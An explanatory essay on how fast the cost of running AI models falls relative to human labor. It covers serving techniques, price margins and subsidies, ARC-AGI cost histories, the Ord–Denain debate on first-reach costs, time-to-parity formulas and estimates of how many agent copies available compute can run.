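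Those figures assume ideal hardware. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* lists two measured runs of DeepSeek V4 Pro. A single user received 216 tokens a second, while 64 simultaneous users received 40 each, or 2,560 in total. Total output was about 12 times higher with 64 users, but the ratio is rough because the runs used different chips. The wait for the first token rose from 0.35 to 4.25 seconds.

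Quantization saves time as well as memory. Halving the bits per parameter halves the time needed to read the model, usually at some risk to accuracy. By Epoch AI's figures, moving Kimi K2.6 from 8 to 4 bits would nearly double the rack's output when serving 100 users. The benefit shrinks in larger batches, where the parameters make up less of the data being read.

*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) measured 12 times as much performance per dollar from Nvidia's B300 chips using 4-bit numbers as from H100s, on the open-weight model Qwen3.5. That comparison changes both the chip and the number format. Epoch AI's chip data suggest that the newer chip generation provides about 2.3 times the peak performance per dollar. The remaining factor of about five also reflects better software and larger, faster memory, so the number format alone probably contributed much less than 12x.

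Speculative decoding uses a small, fast draft model to predict the next several tokens. The main model checks all the predictions in one pass and keeps those that match what it would have written. If each pass yields three tokens instead of one, the hardware reads the main model's parameters a third as often. Epoch AI reports that the best implementations triple the speed of writing tokens at a given batch size. The gain in total output is 1.6x to 2x, because the method doesn't speed up reading prompts.

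The remaining methods deal with the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every earlier token in the conversation. The cache saves the model from reprocessing those tokens at each step, but it takes up memory, and the hardware has to read it for every new token. Kimi K2.6 stores a compressed version. This roughly quadruples the arithmetic needed to relate each new token to the earlier text, which is worthwhile when the processors would otherwise be idle. With sparse attention, the model uses only some of the earlier tokens, which reduces both the reading and the arithmetic.

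These savings matter most for long texts. Epoch AI estimates that the same set of chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second for users with 8,000-token inputs, but 40 times fewer, or 500 million, for users with inputs 16 times as long (128,000 tokens). Coding agents' inputs are often closer to the longer length. In Quilici and colleagues' tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens.

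In the same tests, the B300 had room for nearly twice as much cache as the B200. It has only 50% more memory, but the model takes up much of the space on either chip. The B300 system served 384 agent sessions at once and found 91% of the earlier text it needed in its fast memory, compared with 196 sessions and 73% for the B200 system. Compressing the cache to half its size should free a similar amount of room without a new chip, though the tests did not include this.

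The gains from these methods do not simply multiply. For example, speculative decoding uses spare arithmetic capacity, and a provider that already serves very large batches has little of it.

How well the software suits the chip can matter more than the chip's price. Quilici and colleagues ran the model GLM 5.3 on Nvidia and AMD chips with the same open-source serving software. At high speeds, Nvidia's chips were up to five times as cost-efficient. Tokens from AMD's chips would have cost more even if the chips had been free, because the provider would still have paid for power and hosting. But with AMD's own serving software, AMD's chips beat one of Nvidia's best systems over part of the range.

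### Price cuts and subsidies

If the provider's margin is a fraction m of the price, then

price = cost / (1 − m)

A model that costs 40 cents per million tokens to run sells for $1.60 at a 75% margin and 50 cents at a 20% margin. If competition pushed the margin from 75% to 20%, the price would fall by a factor of 3.2 with no change in cost.

OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in September 2026 that the company had cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% since its launch, Roytburg reports. If OpenAI's costs had stayed the same, it would have needed a profit margin of at least 80% at launch to avoid selling at a loss after the cut, but better serving software may have lowered those costs. Ramp's chief economist attributes the wider fall in prices to competition between AI companies and to customers choosing cheaper models.

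In Epoch AI's 2026 study, Luna matched o3's science score at 1/725 of the price. If the study used Luna's reduced price, which was a fifth of its launch price, the fall at the launch price would have been about 145-fold.

Costs can also fall without prices falling, which raises margins. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* reports that Anthropic's margin rose from −94% in 2024 to about +40% in 2025. This means its costs fell from $1.94 to about 60 cents per dollar of revenue. If its prices and product mix had stayed the same, its unit costs would have fallen more than threefold. Axios does not specify which costs the margin covers, so this is weak evidence about inference alone.

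Subsidies can keep prices low even when costs are high. Axios describes cheap consumer subscriptions as among the most heavily subsidised products, and says that Microsoft reportedly supplies OpenAI with computing power below market rates. Investors have covered the losses so far. OpenAI and Anthropic are widely expected to go public, and shareholders may then push them to raise prices even if inference costs keep falling.

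### Separating the causes

Gundlach and colleagues tried to work out how much each cause contributed to the fall in benchmark prices. To limit the effect of margins, they used the prices of open-weight models, which competition should keep close to cost. They then divided the trend in those prices by the yearly improvement in hardware and counted the rest as algorithmic progress.

| Annual factor, frontier models | GPQA Diamond | AIME (mock papers) |
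|---|---|---|
| Price fall, all models | 5.3x | 11.7x |
| Price fall, open-weight models | 4.6x | 4.7x |
| Ratio of the two, attributed to margins | 1.2x | 2.5x |
| Hardware improvement | 1.43x | 1.43x |
| Remainder | 3.2x | 3.3x |

The first row is the product of the last three. The remainder, about 3x a year, covers everything except hardware and margins. That includes serving software, better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs, so the remainder doesn't measure the contribution of serving software alone.

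The estimates from the two benchmarks agree closely but are imprecise. The GPQA Diamond estimate rests on 35 prices and has a 90% interval of 1.5x to 6.8x, while the AIME estimate rests on 30 prices and has a 90% interval of 1.4x to 7.9x. There were too few open-weight results to make the same estimate for software repairs. The results also depend on including only frontier models. Across all open-weight models, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell just 1.2x a year, less than hardware improvements alone should have produced.

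The assumption that open-weight prices follow costs is reasonable, but the resulting estimate of technical progress could be too high or too low. Roytburg cites evidence that DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and other Chinese companies are fighting a price war. If it was already under way when Gundlach and colleagues collected their prices, which end in November 2025, shrinking margins would make technical progress look faster than it was. But the makers of closed models may have improved their technology faster than the makers of open ones, especially in mathematics, where the two price trends differ most. In that case, some of the 2.5x attributed to margins would be technical progress.

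The hardware figure also needs checking. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of a given amount of computing falls 30% a year, which gives a divisor of 1/0.7, or 1.43. But their source is an Epoch AI page, based on the release prices of complete servers, that they cite under the title "Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year". A 30% gain in performance per dollar lowers the cost by only 23%, which gives a divisor of 1.3. Using 1.3 would raise the GPQA Diamond remainder from 3.2x to 3.5x.

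Epoch AI's newer trend of 49% a year gives 3.1x, which hardly changes the result. The 91% improvement between 2024 and 2025 purchases gives 2.4x. This may overcorrect, because providers were still using many older chips in 2025. But all these hardware figures measure peak arithmetic, and if memory improved more than arithmetic in newer chips, the remainder would be smaller.

Gundlach and colleagues also support their estimate with another study, which found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency with hardware held constant. That gain took two years, from 2023 to 2025, so it comes to about 1.8x a year, which suggests slower progress than 3x. Energy use and price are different measures, so this doesn't refute the 3x estimate, but it is weaker support than a 3.1-fold gain in one year would be. A range of about 2x to 4x a year is a fairer reading of the evidence than a precise 3x.

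The split applies only to 2024 and 2025. Rents for the same chips rose sharply in 2026, so a provider renting at market rates may have paid more for each unit of computing even though newer chips were better. If so, technical progress, lower margins and buyers' moves to cheaper models must have offset that increase as well as produced the whole fall in token prices.

### Which causes can continue

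A fall in margins can happen only once for each capability level. If its costs stay the same, a seller that goes from an 80% margin to none cuts its price fivefold, and any further cut would lose money. But the first company to reach a new level may again be able to charge a high margin, so a similar fall could follow each advance. A similar limit applies to chip prices, since competition that eliminated Nvidia's entire 75% gross margin would make its chips at most four times cheaper.

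Each serving method also has a limit. Batching stops helping when the processors have no spare capacity, and 4-bit parameters can be halved only twice before they reach a single bit. Further progress depends on new methods and on adapting existing ones to new models and chips. That work is still producing gains. Quilici and colleagues report that in their benchmark's first months, developers used it to guide more than 70 contributions to open-source serving software.

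The developer of the first human-level system would probably use all the established serving methods, such as batching and 4-bit numbers, from the start. The system's initial cost would already reflect those savings, so past price falls that came from adopting these methods are a poor guide to how quickly its cost would fall.

Hardware improvement is the steadiest cause of falling inference costs over the long run, but it is slow, and shortages can cancel it for a year or more. At an improvement rate of 49% a year, hardware alone would take more than eleven years to make a system a hundred times cheaper to run. If other technical progress continued at 3x a year, the two together would take about three years.

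## What the first system to reach a level costs, compared with human labor

How long a human-level system stays expensive depends on its starting price as well as on how fast the price falls. The first-reach cost is the inference cost of a task for the first system able to do it at the required level. To compare it with a wage, divide it by what a person is paid for the same task:

r = first-reach cost / human cost of the task

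If r is 1, the system costs the same as human labor on the day it appears, and if r is 100, its cost has to fall a hundredfold to match. Forethought suggests comparing costs one job at a time, because AI is already much better than people at some tasks and much worse at others.

### Paying more to get there sooner

A developer can often reach a level early by spending more on each task. It can let the model reason for longer, run the model many times and pick the best answer, or use a larger model with a higher price per token.

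Running the model many times helps most when correct answers are easy to recognise. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time would solve it 51% of the time with 14 attempts and 90% of the time with 45. The developer can then report a success rate of 90%, but each task costs 45 times as much as a single attempt.

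Spending on inference can partly replace spending on training. Forethought cites estimates that increasing inference tenfold often improves performance about as much as increasing pre-training three- to tenfold. To demonstrate a capability, a developer only needs to pay for the extra inference on a few test problems, which is far cheaper than training a larger model. But regular use requires paying for the extra inference on every task.

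In late 2025, the company Poetiq built software that had Google's Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and revise its answers to the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that this raised the model's score from 31% to 54% and its cost per task from $0.81 to $31, about 38 times as much. A few months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% for $0.96 per task, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*.

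Some of the extra spending does not improve results. On one puzzle from the earlier ARC-AGI-1 test, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000.

High spending on inference can help a system reach a level earlier only once the model is good enough to make use of it, and on some tasks no affordable amount helps. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with interactive games without instructions. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% at a cost of around $10,000. By September, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs these tests, had recorded 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its standard setup.

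### o3 and the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles

The best-documented case of a system that was expensive when it first reached a capability level is OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle in this benchmark shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle follows a different rule. Two people who tried the private test puzzles scored 97% and 98%. Language models improved only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024.

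In December 2024, a preview version of o3 scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished puzzles with six attempts at each, and 87.5% with 1,024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) called this a genuine breakthrough and listed its cost. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

OpenAI never sold the preview version, so it had no price. ARC Prize estimated the cost by multiplying the number of tokens by the price of another OpenAI model. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded an original cost of $6,677 for the 400 public puzzles with six attempts each, which works out to about $60 per million tokens. ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, about $600 per million, in March 2025, and to the price of o3-pro, $80 per million, in December 2025. The table applies all three prices to the published token counts.

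| Puzzles | Attempts per puzzle | Score | Tokens per puzzle | Cost at $60 per million | Cost at $600 per million | Cost at $80 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 unpublished | 6 | 75.7% | 335,000 | $20 | $201 | $27 |
| 100 unpublished | 1,024 | 87.5% | 57 million | $3,420 | $34,200 | $4,560 |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 278,000 | $17 | $167 | $22 |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 24 million | $1,425 | $14,250 | $1,900 |

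ARC Prize's own table still lists $167 for the public puzzles with six attempts, apparently because nobody updated that row the second time.

Before the first of these changes, the philosopher Toby Ord had argued that o3's extreme cost made its score less impressive. Many people replied that the price would soon come down. When Ord (2025) checked in April, the estimate had gone up tenfold. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reported that the more expensive setting might cost $30,000 per puzzle, up from an earlier estimate of about $3,000. The system and its answers stayed the same, so these changes don't measure how fast inference gets cheaper. They show that the cost of first reaching a level can be uncertain by a factor of ten even when the token count is public.

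At the latest price, o3 cost about five times as much as a person when it made six attempts per puzzle and about 900 times as much when it made 1,024. On the unpublished puzzles, each attempt used about 56,000 tokens in both settings and cost about $4.50. A single attempt therefore cost roughly as much as a person, and the gap came from repeated attempts at each puzzle. ARC Prize does not report how o3 would have scored with one attempt.

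The last few puzzles were by far the most expensive. Going from six attempts to 1,024 solved about 12 more of the 100 puzzles and cost about $453,000 more, or $38,000 for each additional puzzle. The value of r therefore depends heavily on which score counts as success.

The comparison also depends on which systems count. ARC Prize noted at the time that a large combination of cheap programs from its competition could already score 81% on its private puzzles. o3 was remarkable because it was a general-purpose model, though OpenAI had trained this version on some of the public puzzles.

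### From $27 to 52 cents

In the same post, ARC Prize predicted that costs would fall dramatically over the following months and years. It advised readers to plan for such systems to compete with human workers fairly soon, which happened within a year for these puzzles.

*Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov '25)* (2025), a forum post, reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% for $0.49 per puzzle in November 2025. The following month, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for $11.64. Willison quotes ARC Prize, which described this result as a roughly 390-fold improvement in efficiency in one year. In early 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98% for $0.52 (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*).

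| Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle | Multiple of the $5 human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 attempts | 75.7% | $27 | 5 |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | $4,560 | 900 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | $0.49 | 0.1 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 | 2.3 |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 | 0.1 |

The cost of scoring about 75% fell roughly 54-fold in eleven months. The 390-fold figure for the higher score is less reliable because it depends on the price assigned to o3. The fall would be about 290-fold at $60 per million tokens and about 2,900-fold at $600.

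o3 never reached the level of the two human testers at any price. If Gemini 3.1 Pro was the first model to score 98%, the cost of first reaching that level was about a tenth of the human cost. On the same set of puzzles, r can therefore be 900 or 0.1, depending on the level required.

### Did the models just learn the puzzles?

Developers may have trained later models on more ARC material, which would make these puzzles cheap to solve without making reasoning in general any cheaper. There is good evidence that the models were trained on such material. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, it gave the model the grids as plain numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours, but the model's reasoning still referred to the numbers by the colours that ARC assigns to them.

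The official test puzzles are not public, so a model can't have memorised them. But Chollet and colleagues argue that a reasoning model can still overfit if it has trained on many of the public puzzles and the private ones are similar enough. They believe this is happening with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but say they cannot tell whether it is deliberate or how much it raises scores.

The puzzles may also need little general ability, since very small systems can solve some of them. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has only 7 million parameters, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. Another system, with 76,000 parameters, scored 20% after about 20 minutes per puzzle on a single consumer graphics card. Neither could do office work, so a low price for solving ARC puzzles is weak evidence about the price of other tasks.

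However, the expensive first system, the o3 preview, had a similar advantage, because OpenAI had trained it on 75% of the public training puzzles. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it said that it had not trained that version directly on ARC-AGI. In *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), ARC Prize reports that the released model scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, down from the preview's 75.7%. OpenAI had also changed the model and reduced the computation available for each answer, and no published test separates the effects of these changes from the effect of the training data.

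The later fall in cost is therefore measured between systems that had all had some exposure to the puzzles. Training on ARC material can explain the fall only to the extent that later models had more of it or used it better. It probably accounts for some of the fall on ARC-AGI-1, but the fall would not look very unusual without it. Costs fell 54-fold in eleven months, and Epoch AI's 2026 data on other benchmarks imply a fall of about 37-fold in the first year after a model reaches a new level.

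### Ord on longer answers and hourly costs

In 2025 Ord argued that AI progress was coming to depend on methods that raise the cost of every use.

Ord's first argument, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, is about reinforcement learning, the training method behind reasoning models. This training makes a model somewhat better at a fixed length of reasoning, and it also lets the model make good use of much longer reasoning. Ord found that most of the gain in the first reasoning models came from the longer reasoning, which in one example was about 30 times as long. That makes each answer about 30 times as expensive, however many people use the model.

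Ord compared the two effects using two charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. Both show scores on the AIME mathematics exam as computation rises about a hundredfold. With more inference, the score rose from roughly 20% to 80%. With more reinforcement learning, it rose from about 33% to 66%, a little over half as far. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training would take nearly four tenfold increases, or roughly 10,000 times as much computation. A later chart for o3 fits this estimate, since four tenfold increases raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

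Developers could afford increases of that size while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of their training budgets. In Ord's illustration, the tenfold increase from o1 to o3 might have raised the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. xAI's charts suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached that point by July 2025. Ord concluded that low-cost gains from reinforcement learning were nearly over and that further progress would rely mostly on longer reasoning.

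His second argument, about the cost of AI agents, uses data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. METR finds out how long skilled people take to do its tasks, which are mostly in software, and then runs a model on them. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon means the model completes half of the tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model takes.

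Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, divides the cost of running a model on a task by the time a person would need for it, which gives an hourly rate that can be compared with a wage. If the model costs $30 to run on a task that would take a person three hours, its rate is $10 an hour. If the length of the tasks AI can complete and the total cost both triple, the rate stays the same and AI is no less competitive than before, since a person would also charge more for a longer task.

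Ord read the rates from a METR chart that shows how each model's horizon grows as it spends more. A human software engineer cost $120 an hour. At their most economical task lengths, the models ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3. Near the limits of their ability, they cost far more:

- Grok 4 cost $13 an hour where its performance began to level off.
- GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks.
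- o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half, its full horizon.

For GPT-5, this means about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour one. The longer task is less than three times as long but costs about 25 times as much. A model also fails about half the tasks at its full horizon. If a buyer could spot failures for free and each retry had the same chance of success, o3's $350 an hour would become $700 per hour of completed work.

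Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour, even at the task lengths where their hourly cost was lowest. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising, and infers that practical use will fall increasingly far behind the horizons METR reports.

Ord is careful about the data. The chart covers few models, and he did not plot the hourly rates against release dates. METR seems to have estimated its prices for OpenAI's reasoning models based on o1, so the true costs could be several times lower. A second METR chart, which counts tokens instead of dollars, shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the others. The models are also old. METR has since estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and Ord's figures don't cover the cost of a task that long.

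### Time horizons with a spending limit

One way to test Ord's concern is to measure the longest tasks a model can do within a budget set at a fraction of the human cost. Any run that exceeds the budget counts as a failure, and recalculating the time horizon on this basis gives an affordable time horizon. If it grows as quickly as the ordinary horizon, progress is not coming from paying a larger share of the human cost, but if it grows more slowly, some of the progress is.

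If human labor costs $120 an hour, a limit of a quarter of the human cost allows the model $30 for each hour of human work, and a limit of one thirty-second allows $3.75. Ord's figures are too sparse to calculate a full trend, but they show how the quarter limit would affect three models. Grok 4 stays within the limit until its performance levels off, so it would keep most of its horizon. GPT-5 stays within it on 45-minute tasks but not on two-hour tasks, so its affordable horizon would be somewhere in between. o3 always costs at least $40 an hour, so it would have no affordable horizon.

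Grok 4 would still qualify under the stricter limit at its most economical task length, where it costs about 1/300 as much as a person. o3's result could easily be wrong, because if METR's estimated price was three times too high, o3's best rate would be about $13 an hour, well within the quarter limit.

A low limit also allows for the other costs of using an agent. Someone has to describe the task, check the result and deal with failures, so a model that costs as much as a person is usually more expensive overall.

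### Denain's reply

Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI responded to Ord in February 2026, accepting much of his argument. He agrees that harder tasks often need more steps and that reinforcement learning has made new tasks possible largely by letting models produce longer outputs, so the first users have to pay a lot. But he disputes that they will have to keep paying that much.

Denain's main example is the FrontierMath comparison described earlier, in which GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting matched the score of o4-mini at a high setting, using 5 million tokens instead of 43 million. The total cost fell only about threefold, but it did so in eight months. At that rate, it would fall about 5x a year, the lower end of the 5x to 10x that Denain considers typical.

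He illustrates the faster rate with an AI system that can perfectly copy the web interface of a complex economic model, initially for $50,000. If the cost falls 10x a year, the same work would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. At 5x a year, it would cost $2,000 after two years.

Denain also relays the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that even the initial cost matters only relative to what a person would charge. At $120 an hour, $50,000 pays for about ten weeks of full-time work. If a person could build the interface in two weeks, the AI system would initially cost about five times as much. If a person needed six months, the AI system would be cheaper from the start.

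Denain also doubts Ord's estimate that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times as much computation. Ord took his slopes from a few points on charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis. Better training methods can change such slopes considerably. Denain cites an experiment, though at a much smaller scale, in which one method improved more than twice as steeply as another. OpenAI had little reason to make this training efficient while it was a small part of the budget.

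His main caveats are the doubts discussed earlier about small and distilled models, which suggest that costs could fall more slowly in future and that the measured decline may overstate the real one. He also says that Epoch AI's own 2025 study of token prices is poor evidence here, because it left out reasoning models and was probably unusually vulnerable to benchmark contamination.

The two positions are mostly compatible. Ord writes that buyers would have to wait for costs to come down, and Denain agrees that the first price can be high. They differ on how much the wait matters. Denain's evidence shows that the cost of a level falls quickly after a system first reaches it, but leaves open whether each new level starts at a higher multiple of the human cost than the one before. Ord's evidence suggests that it does, but his sample is small and the prices are doubtful.

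### Which tasks start above human cost

The available cases fall on both sides of parity, with r ranging from a small fraction to several hundred.

| Task | System | AI cost | Human cost | AI cost as a multiple of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, 87.5% solved | o3 preview | $4,560 each | $5 each | 900 |
| Visual puzzles, 75.7% solved | o3 preview | $27 each | $5 each | 5 |
| Software tasks at the limit of the model's ability | o3 | $350 an hour | $120 an hour | 3 |
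| Two-hour software tasks | GPT-5 | $120 an hour | $120 an hour | 1 |
| Software tasks at the most economical length | Grok 4 | $0.40 an hour | $120 an hour | 0.003 |

Compared with human labor, AI is probably even cheaper on exam questions than on the cheapest software tasks. In Epoch AI's 2026 data, o3 answered PhD-level science questions for about $0.30 each when it was one of the leading models, which would pay for nine seconds of a specialist's time at $120 an hour.

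o3 was thus very cheap compared with a person on science questions, and its preview version was very expensive on puzzles. The difference comes largely from the human side of the comparison. People find the puzzles easy and solve them for a few dollars, while the science questions require years of training. First-reach cost is likely to exceed human cost where a task is easy for people but makes a model search through many possibilities, or where it is close to the longest the model can manage.

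No comparable measurement exists for a whole job, which would include tasks of both kinds. Suppose a job consists of 100 tasks that take a person equally long, and an AI system does 95 of them at a hundredth of the human cost and the other five at 50 times the human cost. The system would cost about 2.5 times as much as the worker, almost all of it for those five tasks. An employer would spend less by giving the system the 95 cheap tasks and paying a person to do the rest.

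## From one costly system to many cheap ones

If an AI system does a whole job for 2.5 times a worker's pay and its cost falls 10x a year, it will cost the same as the worker in about five months. At the same rate, a system that starts at 900 times the human cost, as the o3 preview did on visual puzzles at its most expensive setting, would take almost three years.

### The time to cost parity

Cost parity is the point at which an AI system does a task for the same money as a human worker. If the cost falls by a steady annual factor, then

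time to parity in years = ln(first-reach cost / human cost) / ln(annual factor)

| Starting cost | Falling 2x a year | 5x | 10x | 50x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the human cost | 3.3 years | 1.4 years | 1.0 year | 0.6 years |
| 100 times | 6.6 years | 2.9 years | 2.0 years | 1.2 years |
| 1,000 times | 10.0 years | 4.3 years | 3.0 years | 1.8 years |

The 5x and 10x columns mark the ends of the range that Gundlach and colleagues found for how fast the price of running a benchmark falls. The 2x column is close to Zhu's average for the whole market, and 50x is the median from Epoch AI's 2025 study of token prices.

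Each tenfold increase in the starting cost adds the same amount of time, so even a large error in that cost has a limited effect on the date of parity. The estimated cost of the o3 preview was uncertain by a factor of ten, which moves the date by one year if costs fall 10x a year. An error in the annual factor can matter more, since every wait in the table would be more than three times as long at 2x a year instead of 10x. Wage growth has little effect. If pay rose 3% a year, a two-year wait at 10x a year would be about nine days shorter.

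### Slowdowns, steps and floors

The formula assumes that the cost falls at a constant rate. But in Epoch AI's 2026 study, the fall slowed over two years from 75x a year to 4.7x a year. Suppose the rate declines evenly over those two years and then stays at 4.7x.

| Starting cost | Time to parity if the fall slows | Time to parity at a steady 13x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the human cost | 7 months | 11 months |
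| 100 times | 16 months | 22 months |
| 1,000 times | 32 months | 32 months |

Because much of the fall comes early, a system on the slowing path reaches parity sooner than the study's 13x average suggests, unless it starts at more than about a thousand times the human cost. But extrapolating from the first few months, at a steady 75x a year, would predict parity in 19 months for a system that started at 1,000 times the human cost, which is more than a year too early.

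Prices also fall in steps. The price of matching GPT-4's performance on GPQA Diamond stayed at $15 or more per million tokens for over 11 months, then dropped to 50 cents in about a week. At the fitted rate of 40x a year, the formula predicts that a buyer who could afford $10 would wait 4 months and one who could afford only 50 cents would wait 14. Both would actually have waited between 11 and 12 months.

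Some of the cost of using an AI system may not fall with the price of inference. Suppose a person charges $100 for a task, and an employer who gives it to an AI system must spend $20 on describing the task and checking the result. Inference then has to fall to $80:

time to parity = ln(first-reach cost / (human cost − fixed cost)) / ln(annual factor)

If inference starts at $10,000 and its cost falls 10x a year, this takes 2.1 years instead of 2.0. If the instructions and checks cost $90, it takes three years, and if they cost $100, the system never reaches parity. A fixed cost therefore barely delays parity unless it is close to what the person charges. But it limits the eventual saving, since with $20 of fixed costs the system can never be more than five times cheaper than the person.

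### A comparison with earlier technologies

A fall of 13x a year is very fast by historical standards. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, compare it to the price of a $50,000 car falling to $296 in two years. Their "price of thought" is the lowest cost of reaching a given score. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) stresses that this differs from the average price of AI services.

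Roodman and Bye estimate that inference costs fell four times faster than the price of DNA sequencing, six times faster than that of computing, 18 times faster than that of lithium batteries and 54 times faster than that of electricity. These multiples are ratios of the logarithms of the yearly declines. For example, inference costs fell 13x a year and the price of DNA sequencing fell 1.84x, and ln 13 / ln 1.84 is about 4.2. The yearly rates for batteries and electricity are approximations calculated from the multiples. The last column below shows how long each technology took to become 100 times cheaper at its average rate. A system that costs 100 times as much as a human would take the same time to reach the human cost at that rate.

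| Technology | Period | Annual factor | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed benchmark score | 2023 to 2026 | 13x | 1.8 years |
| DNA sequencing | 2001 to 2025 | 1.84x | 7.6 years |
| Computing | 1940 to 2001 | 1.51x | 11 years |
| Lithium batteries | 1991 to 2024 | About 1.15x | About 32 years |
| Electricity | The century to 1973 | About 1.05x | About 97 years |

The AI series is by far the shortest. Roodman and Bye say that coarser evidence suggests a similar rate back to November 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3, but that still covers only five years. A period that short can fall entirely within an unusually fast stretch, whereas an average over several decades includes slow stretches too. Comparing AI with the fastest three years of each older technology would be fairer and would probably narrow the gap. Tom's Hardware adds that the electricity series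 ends too early to include the growth of solar power.

A kilowatt-hour is also the same product every year, whereas developers can tune models to well-known tests. Hindustan Times doubts that such tuning alone could explain the fall in inference costs.

Nils Lehr, a reader of the article, asked how much of the fall in prices comes from investors covering AI companies' losses. If sellers had gone from a 50% margin in 2023 to selling at half their cost in 2026, that would have cut prices fourfold. At 13x a year, prices would fall about 2,200-fold over those three years, so costs would still have fallen about 550-fold, or about 8x a year. The subsidy would have to be far larger than this to explain most of the trend, and at Anthropic, at least, margins rose in 2025.

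The other objection, from a reader called Mira, was that open-ended work also needs retries, software around the model, automatic checks and a person who approves the result. She expected the total cost to fall much more slowly than 13x a year. This is the more serious objection for jobs, since none of the study's benchmarks includes that work. How soon these added costs slow the decline depends on their size. In the example with $20 of fixed costs, the total falls from $10,020 to $1,020 in the first year, almost as fast as inference alone. The decline slows sharply only in the fourth year, when the total goes from $30 to $21 and the system is already much cheaper than the person doing the job.

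### How many copies can run at once

A cheap system may still be scarce. The number of copies that can run at the same time is

copies = available compute / compute per copy

Suppose a provider's chips can run a million copies, and each copy costs the provider $10 an hour and sells for $50. If a competitor forces the price down to $12, customers pay about a quarter as much, but the chips still run a million copies. If customers want more than that at $12, the provider has to ration copies or raise the price again, so a shortage of chips can keep margins high. If engineers instead halve the computation each copy needs, the same chips can run two million copies, and the cost of each falls to $5 an hour.

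The cheaper a system is to run, the more copies a company can run on the same budget. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure from July to September 2026, or about $4.5 million an hour. That would pay for about 900 copies of a system that costs $5,000 an hour to run, a hundred times a wage of $50. At $50 an hour, it would pay for 90,000 copies, and at 50 cents, 9 million. The real numbers would be lower, because Anthropic also has to train models and serve its existing customers.

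The number of copies can grow quickly even if nobody cuts prices. The capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6x in the latest year Epoch AI has estimated, because companies bought more chips and better ones. Another rough measure of that capacity, the combined speed at which AI chips can read their memory, has grown 4.1x a year, according to Epoch AI. Better models and software also reduce the computation each copy needs, by roughly 3x a year if Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of technical progress applies. Combining the 4.6x and 3x rates, the number of copies the world could run would grow about 14x a year. At that rate, 10,000 copies in a system's first year would become about 26 million three years later, provided the system kept the same share of the chips. However, the 3x estimate comes from exam questions and has a wide margin of error.

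How much work AI copies can do depends on their speed as well as their number. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very rapid progress, predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to use only 6% of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. Measured in hours of human thought, they would do as much as 50 million copies at human speed.

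### Epoch AI's estimate of the agent population

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated how many agents the chips of the next two years could run. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, define an agent as one continuously running session of a model like those behind today's coding tools. The calculation has four steps:

1. Project shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027, because the supply of this memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make.
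2. Work out how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 that memory would allow.
3. Multiply by the number of agents that one such chip can run at once.
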